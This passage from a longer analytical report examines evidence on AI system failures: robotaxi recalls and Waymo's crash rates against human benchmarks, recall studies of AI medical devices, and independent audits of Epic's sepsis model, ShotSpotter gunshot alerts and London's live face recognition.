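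The company's later account of the fault supports NHTSA's concern. On 19 August Avride filed a recall of 223 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the software could make a vehicle veer or merge into the next lane without leaving enough room for a vehicle already there. Avride traced this to cases where the software made a wrong sideways move with high confidence, and it acknowledged that the operator could have too little time to prevent a collision.

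Crash reports include only the occasions on which human monitoring failed, because nobody has to file a report when a monitor grabs the wheel in time to prevent a crash. Judging whether monitors are useful would also require a count of their successful interventions. Avride says it reviewed takeovers and near misses alongside the crashes, but its recall report doesn't give the number of either.

The case shows that a human in the seat isn't a sufficient safeguard against a sudden swerve. Accordingly, Avride's main updates restrict when the software may change lanes, and a further update warns the operator of a possible collision.

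The case also illustrates that recall dates are a poor guide to when a system was dangerous. Avride says it finished installing the main fix on 27 April, nine days before NHTSA opened its investigation and almost four months before the recall. A chart of recalls would place the problem in August, when by Avride's account it was over. The Machine Record's register entry on the case, *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, lists the recall as the latest event and doesn't record an end to the investigation.

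Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has issued similar recalls. In December 2025 it recalled the software on 332 vehicles because they sometimes crossed lane lines unnecessarily near junctions (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*). It issued another recall in July 2026 over driving with reduced visibility near emergency scenes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) lists the risks as crashing and impeding first responders.

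### Recalls of medical AI

Medical devices have a longer history of regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This route doesn't require a prospective study in patients, and two groups of researchers have asked whether untested devices are more likely to be recalled.

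*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 of them (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events. The study counted each pairing of a recall with a device as one event, so a single device could appear many times.

Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) fell within a year of authorisation, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. The 43% is a share of recall events, not of devices. An estimated 96.6% of devices had no recall in their first year.

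The researchers also checked whether the FDA's summary of each device mentioned any clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or on existing patient data. After adjusting for company type, authorisation period and medical speciality, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if 4% of devices with reported validation had a recall, that ratio would imply about 10% of the others did.

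Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices from their authorisation, as early as 1995, until a recall or the end of August 2024. Companies recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 458 days. The study measured time to recall, which accounts for older devices having had longer to be recalled.

At any given time, devices with missing information on clinical studies were 1.39 times as likely to be recalled as devices with published studies, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52. The data are therefore compatible with a recall risk 16% lower, no difference, or a risk three and a half times as high. The paper's conclusion that missing information "was associated with a higher chance of recall" is firmer than the interval supports.

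The two studies also draw on largely the same devices, so they aren't independent confirmations. Together, they make a link between missing evidence and recalls plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

### Why missing validation may not be the cause

Even a solid link between missing validation and recalls wouldn't prove that skipping validation causes recalls, since the type of company may affect both. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of recall events and nearly 99% of recalled units. Among recalled devices, 78% of those from established public companies and 97% of those from smaller public companies lacked validation, compared with 40% of those from private companies.

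Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press public companies to launch quickly. Another explanation is that public companies sell more devices. If one scanner is in 20 hospitals and an equally good one is in 2,000, the second will run into a rare fault much sooner and is more likely to be recalled. The researchers adjusted for the type of company but not for how many patients each device had served.

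Some of the "unvalidated" devices may also have had tests that their makers never described publicly. Lee and colleagues list their reliance on published summaries as a limitation. They propose that the FDA require prospective testing or let clearances lapse if no confirming data arrive. That is a reasonable precaution for software that helps doctors make diagnoses, but we can't estimate from the recall figures how many faults it would prevent.

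### Why a recall isn't a count of injured patients

A recall means that a product had a defect that needed correcting, whether or not it had injured anyone. In the study by Lee and colleagues, 109 recall events for errors in diagnosis or measurement covered 935,063 units. That figure does not show how many patients received a wrong result or were harmed by one.

Not every recall of an AI device concerns the AI. The FDA's category includes whole machines that contain some AI, and 27 of the 182 events involved physical or biochemical hazards. The statistics can include a scanner recalled for a loose part even if its image-reading software works.

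Harm can also occur without a recall. If software misses a tumour but its overall error rate is what the maker said it would be, there may be no defect to correct. Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, so their data also leave out some corrections.

The FDA's database of adverse events, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), should give a closer view of what happens to patients. Ren and colleagues combined it with reports from a second monitoring tool. Devices that appeared in both sources had 2.77 times the recall risk (interval 0.87 to 14.28). For devices with reports of incorrect use, the ratio was 3.33 (interval 0.97 to 10.71). Both intervals include no effect, though most of each range indicates higher risk.

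The finding on incorrect use suggests that some problems arise when people operate the device, which a test of the algorithm alone would miss. Still, some link between complaints and recalls is almost inevitable, since complaints are one way companies learn that a product needs to be recalled. The reports also include problems with temperature and labelling, so a raw count of MAUDE entries for AI devices would be a poor measure of harm from AI. Like the incident databases, they also omit errors that nobody notices.

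### Where no comparable duty exists

The crash order can require a company to file a report within five days. The United States has no comparable federal reporting duty for hiring software, credit scores, police face matching or the fraud scores that welfare agencies use. The order also excludes delivery robots on pavements, because it covers vehicles made mainly for public roads.

The European Union plans to close part of this gap with Article 73 of its AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers normally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, or 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include violations of fundamental rights as well as deaths and serious damage to health, property or the environment, so the duty can cover discrimination by a hiring system.

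The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems shortly before they were due to take effect in August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, including hiring, credit scoring, welfare and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

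## How driverless cars compare with human drivers

Nearly all the evidence on driverless crash rates is about Waymo, the only company that publishes its driverless mileage. Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers in the same cities, and the gap is widest for crashes that cause serious injuries. It is still too early to say how they compare on deaths.

### How researchers build the comparison

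Comparing driverless cars with human drivers requires an outcome that is recorded for both, which rules out scraped bumpers and other trivial damage. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that injure someone, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes that cause a serious injury or death.

Towing is a less reliable sign of a bad crash for an automated car than for the other vehicle, because companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if it is barely damaged. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed the federal reports from all robotaxi companies and found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, against 159 in which the other party's vehicle was.

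Researchers then calculate crash rates per mile, which depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. When two human drivers collide, the human total includes both cars' miles, but when a Waymo car collides with a human driver, Waymo's total includes only its own car's miles. The fair benchmark is therefore 3.3. Measured against 1.9, a robotaxi that drove like an average person would appear to crash over 70% more often.

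The figures for human drivers have to come from roads similar to those the driverless cars use. Waymo uses police records and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and leaves out motorways.

NHTSA also estimates that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are missing from police records. Dividing by 0.68 to correct for this raises human drivers' injury-crash rate by 47%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so those comparisons probably make its cars look slightly worse than they should.

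The next adjustment is for where the cars drive within a city, which can change the result considerably. As an invented example, suppose people crash 6 times per million miles in the centre and twice in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. They average 2.8 crashes per million miles. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving in the centre, people with the same mix of streets would average 4.8. After the adjustment, a fleet with one crash per million miles has a crash rate 79% lower than people's, rather than 64% lower.

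The last step is to calculate a confidence interval, because crashes are partly a matter of luck. Even if a fleet's underlying risk never changed, it would crash more often in some months than in others. The 95% interval is the range of underlying rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. It is roughly the count plus or minus twice its square root, so the interval for 100 crashes is about 80 to 120. With only a handful of crashes, researchers need an exact calculation.

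### Waymo's own results

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo applied this method to 56.7 million driverless miles, up to the end of January 2025. Their peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), reported statistically significant reductions in injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes. The largest reduction was at junctions, where injury crashes with other vehicles were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% interval 87% to 99%). Waymo was not significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types studied.

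The company has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. It publishes percentages and the number of crashes avoided, from which the approximate totals follow:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |

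The difference between 3 and 58 is too large to be due to luck, even though three is a small number. The exact 95% interval for three events is 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99% if the human benchmark is right.

The percentage reductions have also held steady as the fleet has grown. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reported 13 airbag crashes over 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco by the end of 2024, 83% fewer than the 78 expected. The reduction was 82% at 220 million miles in March 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update*, and still 82% three months later.

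Among the common types of injury crash, Waymo's reduction is smallest for rear-end collisions. It had 88, which is 48% fewer than the expected 169. Because its reductions in other types are much larger, rear-end collisions make up almost half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers.

A cautious car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it. In a smaller set of crashes that IIHS studied, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo cars 13 times, and Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles twice. Waymo cars rear-ended others at a rate 91% below the human rate and were rear-ended at a rate 40% below it, although the uncertainty interval for the second figure includes no difference. It is therefore still possible that Waymo cars lose some of the benefit of their caution by braking in ways that surprise the drivers behind them.

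### The independent check by IIHS

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made their own comparison for IIHS, which funded the study. They used Waymo's mileage but took their human benchmark from police records in California, Arizona and Texas. They left out Waymo's minor crashes instead of adding an estimate of the crashes that people don't report. They didn't adjust for where within each area the cars drove. The study is a preprint submitted to a journal.

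The 68% reduction mentioned earlier comes from comparing Waymo's 64 crashes over 49.96 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, with a rate of 4.06 per million miles for human drivers.

The square root of 64 is 8, so the quick approximation gives 48 to 80 crashes. The exact interval is 49.3 to 81.7, or 0.99 to 1.64 per million miles. Even the top of that interval is 60% below the human rate.

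The results for single cities are much less certain:

| Area | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 131 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 38 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 21 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 1.9 | 4% more |

The Austin figure is based on too few crashes to show whether Waymo is safer than human drivers. Waymo had two crashes, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. Two crashes are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it.

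San Francisco's 35% is also imprecise, with an interval from about 4% to 58%, and it probably understates the true difference. Waymo drove mainly in the city, while the human benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Police in the San Francisco area may also record fewer minor crashes, which would make the human rate look too low. More than half of the human crashes in their records involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% below the human rate, based on only five crashes.

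### How much depends on judging which crashes count

The IIHS data include 372 Waymo crashes in driverless operation. Comparing all of them with human police reports would give Waymo 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% above the human rate. The researchers were confident that a person would have reported only 25 of the 372, and counting just those would put Waymo 88% below the human rate. The 68% figure counts those 25 and another 39 that the researchers classed as "maybe".

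The three researchers coded a case when at least two of them agreed, and discussed the rest. They then checked the results against signs of police involvement in the federal reports, which appeared in 16% of the crashes they had rejected, 42% of those they were unsure about and 68% of those they were confident about including. They took this as evidence that their method was conservative.

That is doubtful, because 16% of a large group is a lot of crashes. Across all companies, these shares imply that police were involved in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 the researchers counted. If the same shares apply to Waymo's driverless crashes, police were involved in about 83 of them rather than 64. Waymo's rate would still be 59% below the human rate. Officers may also be more likely to come when the car has no driver.

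The researchers' judgement affects the size of the reduction, but it is implausible that they made enough errors to erase it. They would have had to be wrong about 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes they rejected, or 45%.

### What insurance claims add

Insurance claims can include crashes that nobody reported to the police. Third-party claims are also closer to a measure of fault, because they are other people's demands for compensation. The reinsurer Swiss Re led two studies of these claims with Waymo. The first, which Di Lillo and colleagues published in *Heliyon* in 2024, covered 3.8 million driverless miles. Property damage claims were 76% less frequent than for human drivers, and there were no bodily injury claims.

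The later study covered about 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. It also compared Waymo with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety equipment. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%.

Two Waymo-linked researchers, Gode and Victor, co-wrote both the *Heliyon* study and the paper by Kusano and colleagues, so the insurance work isn't fully independent. It is still useful because it uses a different kind of record and reaches a similar conclusion.

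### Why deaths are so hard to compare

Deaths are rare enough that a fleet can drive for years without one and still be as dangerous as human drivers. By the rule of three, if a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on its death rate is about 3/*n* deaths per mile.

The rule follows from the chance of seeing no deaths in *n* miles, which is e^(−*rn*) if the true rate is *r* deaths per mile. That chance falls to 5% when *rn* reaches about 3, so a higher rate would be unlikely to produce a record with no deaths. By the same reasoning, the first Swiss Re study, which found no injury claims over 3.8 million miles, was compatible with a true rate of up to 0.8 claims per million miles.

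*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock from the US research organisation RAND, estimated that automated cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the study's simplest calculation. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million.

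Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026 and was adding over 4 million a week, so it has now driven more than that distance. Whether it passes the test depends on how many deaths there were.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of driverless cars in the federal reports from 2021 to 2024. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes in its results to June 2026, and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. It reports about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, so between zero and three of these were fatal. The true number of fatal crashes could be higher, because Waymo leaves out cases for which it couldn't obtain a police report.

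The IIHS data offer a more suitable human benchmark than the national death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. In these data, drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles on ordinary streets in the same urban areas, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national one partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each car. At this rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over their 271.3 million miles.

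| Waymo's fatal crashes | Chance of so few if the cars were as deadly as human drivers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 or fewer | 2% |
| 2 or fewer | 6% |
| 3 or fewer | 15% |

The data would already be good evidence that Waymo is less deadly than human drivers if there had been at most one fatal crash, but only encouraging if there had been three. A few crashes can therefore change the conclusion, though the calculation is rough because the human rate comes from earlier years and doesn't include Atlanta.

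Measuring the death rate precisely would take far longer. Estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need 42 years to drive that far, although its fleet is growing.

These results are consistent with Kalra and Paddock, who asked whether test driving could prove cars safe before their release. Waymo reached these distances by running a service for customers. Before release, it relies on other evidence, such as its own simulations, which are weaker evidence than deaths on the road but are available before anyone is killed. In one simulation of reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it took the role of the vehicle that had started them, and 82% when it took the role of the other vehicle.

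### Is the human benchmark too generous?

Critics can reasonably object that Waymo made its own benchmark. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS data give about 1.3. Correcting the lower figure for unreported crashes raises it to about 1.9. The remaining difference, a factor of about 3.5, presumably comes mostly from using the city rather than the whole urban area and from giving more weight to the busy streets where Waymo drives. That is a large adjustment, although Waymo publishes the map data needed to check it.

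The choice of benchmark has little effect on the estimated reduction in injury crashes, because Waymo counts crashes more broadly for both its own cars and human drivers. It includes any alleged injury, while IIHS excluded minor ones that people probably wouldn't have reported. Across all cities, Waymo's figures are 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The IIHS figures are 0.28 and 1.49, a reduction of 81%. Both of Waymo's rates are about two and a half times as high as the IIHS rates.

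An even harsher test compares Waymo's broad count with the uncorrected human rate from IIHS. This comparison mixes different years and is biased against Waymo, yet Waymo's rate is still 55% lower. The modelling choices therefore affect the estimated size of the benefit, but not whether there is one.

All of these studies rely on Waymo for mileage. But if its cars were no better than human drivers, Waymo would have had to overstate its miles threefold to produce a false 68% reduction. IIHS also has a connection to Waymo's researchers, since Teoh and Kidd helped them and others write a checklist for studies of this kind.

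### Drunk drivers, slow streets and empty cars

The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that beating this average doesn't by itself make a car "safe". A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. Sober, attentive drivers would have to crash at less than a third of the average rate to match Waymo in the IIHS study.

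The right benchmark for a robotaxi depends on who would otherwise be driving. The average human driver is probably too easy to beat if the robotaxi replaces a professional driver, but too strict a standard if it takes home someone who would have driven drunk. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis in San Francisco with human Uber and other ride-hail drivers, but Waymo had then reported only about one million driverless miles from its pilot service. Waymo says public data on ride-hail drivers still don't cover a wide enough range of crashes for its own comparison.

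The results also apply only to the kinds of streets where the cars have driven. Both Waymo and IIHS leave out motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo's cars may also drive on a different mix of ordinary streets than people do. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, though the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human crashes. Slower roads should make crashes milder, which would favour Waymo. Darkness may count against it, since 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes, and people crash more often late at night. Neither study could adjust for time of day because the traffic data are annual averages.

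Empty cars complicate the injury figures in particular. In 31 of the 64 crashes IIHS counted, nobody was in the Waymo car, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that cause an injury. Waymo replies that its count includes people outside its cars and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board. The second point is persuasive because Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

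Robotaxis drive some miles empty, on the way to their next customer or to a charger, whereas a person driving to work is always transporting somebody. Waymo doesn't say what share of its miles are empty. If it were half, the IIHS figure of 1.28 crashes per million miles would become 2.56 per million miles with a passenger, only 37% below the human rate. Human ride-hail drivers also drive without passengers, so this matters mainly when robotaxis replace private cars.

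Waymo argues that its service could cause a net increase in crashes only if it increased total driving by more than 80%. This understates its case, because robotaxis have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. They would have to drive more than five times the miles they replaced before injury crashes increased.

### Crashes that someone else caused

Waymo and IIHS count every crash that meets their criteria, regardless of fault, which Waymo says is a legal question. Some readers conclude that counting crashes this way is unfair to Waymo because other people cause most of its crashes. IIHS judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 cases.

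However, the human benchmark also includes drivers who did nothing wrong, so leaving out blameless crashes for only one side would bias the result. Counting every crash also usefully includes those in which a robotaxi behaves legally but awkwardly, such as by stopping where nobody expects it to. The insurance studies are the best available evidence on fault, and they favour Waymo too.

### Can the results be applied to other companies?

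The crash rates of robotaxis from Tesla, Zoox and Avride remain unknown, and Waymo's figures don't apply to them. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 police-reportable crashes before the company took them off the road in 2023, according to IIHS. Right-angle collisions made up 29% of those crashes, compared with 17% of Waymo's. Cruise's cars may have handled junctions badly, or driven more in places with many junctions.

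Because mileage data were missing, Jang compared the types of crashes automated cars have rather than the number. He used a language model to sort written accounts of 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 by type, then compared those that happened in driverless operation with a national sample of police-recorded crashes. Depending on which crashes he included, the share of driverless crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% of the share for human drivers. For crashes involving only one vehicle, the driverless share was 19% to 56% of the human share.

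As with the incident databases, a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean a lower rate. The sample also provides little evidence about Waymo's competitors, since Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes even under the broader of Jang's two definitions.

His result on rear-end collisions offers a hint about companies other than Waymo. Automated cars rear-ended another vehicle about once for every eight times they were rear-ended, while human drivers do each equally often. Without Waymo's crashes, the ratio was about one to seven, but the uncertainty interval ran from zero to almost one to two.

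### What a crash rate leaves out

Waymo's results pool every software version since the start of its driverless service, so a new fault changes them slowly. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes for two weeks, at 4 million miles a week, it would cause about five extra injury crashes. The overall reduction would fall from 82.1% to 81.6%, which Waymo's website would still round to 82%.

The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records don't list vehicles that weren't hit. If a robotaxi swerves and another driver hits a lamp post while avoiding it, the federal order may require a report, but the crash won't appear in Waymo's rate. The rate also excludes collisions with a Waymo car waiting in a legal parking space, since police data treat parked cars as fixed objects.

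The crash rate doesn't include traffic violations or near misses. If a robotaxi runs a red light at an empty junction, passes a stopped school bus, or drives into a closed construction zone without hitting anything, those miles still count as safe.

A driving fault can be dangerous long before it causes a crash. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 1,000 stopped school buses, and on one occasion in 10,000 a child is in the way. The expected number of injured children is 0.1, so there is about a 90% chance that nobody gets hurt and the crash rate doesn't change. If the fleet grows a hundredfold and the fault remains, it will hit about ten children.

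## What independent audits found in systems that flag people

Hospitals, police forces, welfare offices and employers use software that picks out some people for closer attention. Its mistakes often go unrecorded, so auditors have to review its output to find them. Audits found that most sepsis and gunshot alerts led to nothing, while London's live face recognition raised very few false alerts. In Amsterdam, auditors found that correcting a bias against one group produced a bias against another.

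### What an audit needs

An auditor needs the system's outputs, including those for people it didn't flag. With only the alerts, the auditor can measure the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct), but not how many cases the system missed. The auditor also needs a source, independent of the system, for the truth about each person. If a fraud team investigates only the claimants with high scores, nobody learns how much fraud there is among the rest.

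Independent testing matters because the results depend on which patients the tester includes, what counts as a case and how high a score triggers an alert. A developer can defend each of these choices and still report a figure that makes the system look better than it is. In an external validation, outsiders make the choices and test the system on data the developer didn't use.

When an audit finds a problem, the fault may be in the model, the threshold (the score that triggers an alert), the data, or how people respond to the alert. A hospital can change a threshold in an afternoon, but that won't help if the model's scores don't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

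### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is organ damage caused by an extreme reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, so only 12% of its alerts were correct. Just 183 of those 843 patients hadn't received antibiotics in time, and they are the ones an alert could most obviously have helped.

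The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, while Fierce Healthcare reports that the company's own documents gave 0.76 to 0.83.

Epic replied that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do first, and that Michigan had chosen a low threshold suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the low AUC suggests a problem with the model. Tuning might have improved the AUC, though nobody tested that at the time. Epic also denied that the model was secret, because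 its customers can see the full formula.

### Why the developer's figure was higher

Singh, who led the Michigan study, said that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis but had defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model was learning to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised.

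The model also used antibiotics as one of its predictors. Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis, and doctors have already ordered antibiotics for 70 of them. A score that uses those orders flags all 70, but only 6 of the other 30. Its detection rate is 76% across all the patients, but 20% among those whom doctors have overlooked.

*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports on a later study that measured this effect in 77,000 Michigan patients. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

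Patients also differ between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A performance figure that a developer publishes after an honest test in one hospital can therefore be wrong for another.

### The revised sepsis model

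Epic released a second version in 2022, which addressed some of these criticisms and lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first.

| | Original version | Revised version |
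|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Correct alerts when catching 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The improvement seems real. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The alerts were live during the study, so they could have prompted some of the tests and prescriptions that the researchers used to identify sepsis, but recorded sepsis rates didn't rise after the hospitals switched to the new version.

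To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital system had to set its alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss most of its sepsis cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

The 60% is also too high. The model can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If the model detects 60% of the remaining 70%, it detects about 42% of all sepsis cases.

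The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,951 stays in three Boston-area hospitals. The revised model, which the hospitals hadn't tuned, ran silently, so its alerts couldn't influence treatment. Its AUC was 0.86 when the researchers judged each patient by their highest score, but 0.62 when they checked, hour by hour, whether a score correctly predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The share of correct alerts was 14.5% by the first method and 4% by the second, which means 24 false alerts for each true one.

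The hourly figure is closer to a nurse's experience, since nurses receive alerts one at a time and don't know which one will carry the patient's highest score. The figure is somewhat strict, because it counts an alert ten hours before sepsis as false even though that alert might be useful.

To reduce the number of alerts, Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a while after the first. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later, better-timed alerts. A hospital would have to test the effect of silencing on its own patients. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version, according to Epic.

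### Gunshots that nobody can confirm

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones used to detect gunfire. An algorithm flags sounds that may be gunshots and estimates where they came from, then a reviewer at the company listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. The system flags places, but officers who respond to an alert may stop the people they find there.

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) covers 50,176 alerts over 17 months. Police recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556. The inspector general's figure of 9.1% is the share of all alerts, and the share of alerts with a recorded outcome is 10.9%.

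New York's figures are similar. The city comptroller's *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System* (2024) reports that only 13% of alerts identified confirmed shootings. Smart Cities Dive adds that the share reached 20% when the system performed best.

SoundThinking, the company that owns ShotSpotter, denies that the other alerts are false. It argues in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that an alert "is, itself, digital evidence that gunfire occurred". The company has a point, because finding no bullet casings doesn't prove that nobody fired. The gunman may have driven away, or used a revolver, which doesn't eject casings. The Chicago report cites research from Washington in which only 12.4% of gunfire incidents led to an emergency call, though that research relied on ShotSpotter data.

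But an alert can't serve as proof that it was correct. The audits therefore show that at least roughly one in ten alerts involved gunfire, but the true share is unknown. Testers could measure it much better by firing guns and setting off fireworks at recorded times and checking which ones the company reports.

The audits are more informative about whether the alerts are useful than about whether they are accurate. Chicago's deputy inspector general said her report was "not about technological accuracy", according to the digital rights group EFF (2021). About nine out of ten police responses to alerts produced no documented evidence of a gun crime, whatever made the noise.

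Part of the fault lies in ShotSpotter's threshold for reporting a sound as gunfire, or at least in the incentives for setting it. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that ShotSpotter had met its contractual targets. But the contract has no penalty for false positives, according to the Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, so the company has a reason to report sounds that may not be gunfire.

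How police use the alerts is also a problem. In Chicago, 1,056 alerts led to a documented stop. The inspector general found evidence that some officers had come to see people differently in areas with frequent alerts, so a person there can attract suspicion because of noises that nobody has linked to them.

### Live face recognition in Britain

British police use live face recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, tests the software. NPL avoids ShotSpotter's problem by including people whose identities it knows. In 2022, 401 volunteers walked repeatedly past police cameras in London crowds, and NPL can test new software on the recordings.

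The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found that the program recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist, at a threshold that police have used. With 18,000 faces on the list, it raised a false alert for about one in 5,700 people who weren't on it. With 1,800 faces, the rate fell to one in 57,000, because a shorter list offers fewer chances of an accidental resemblance.

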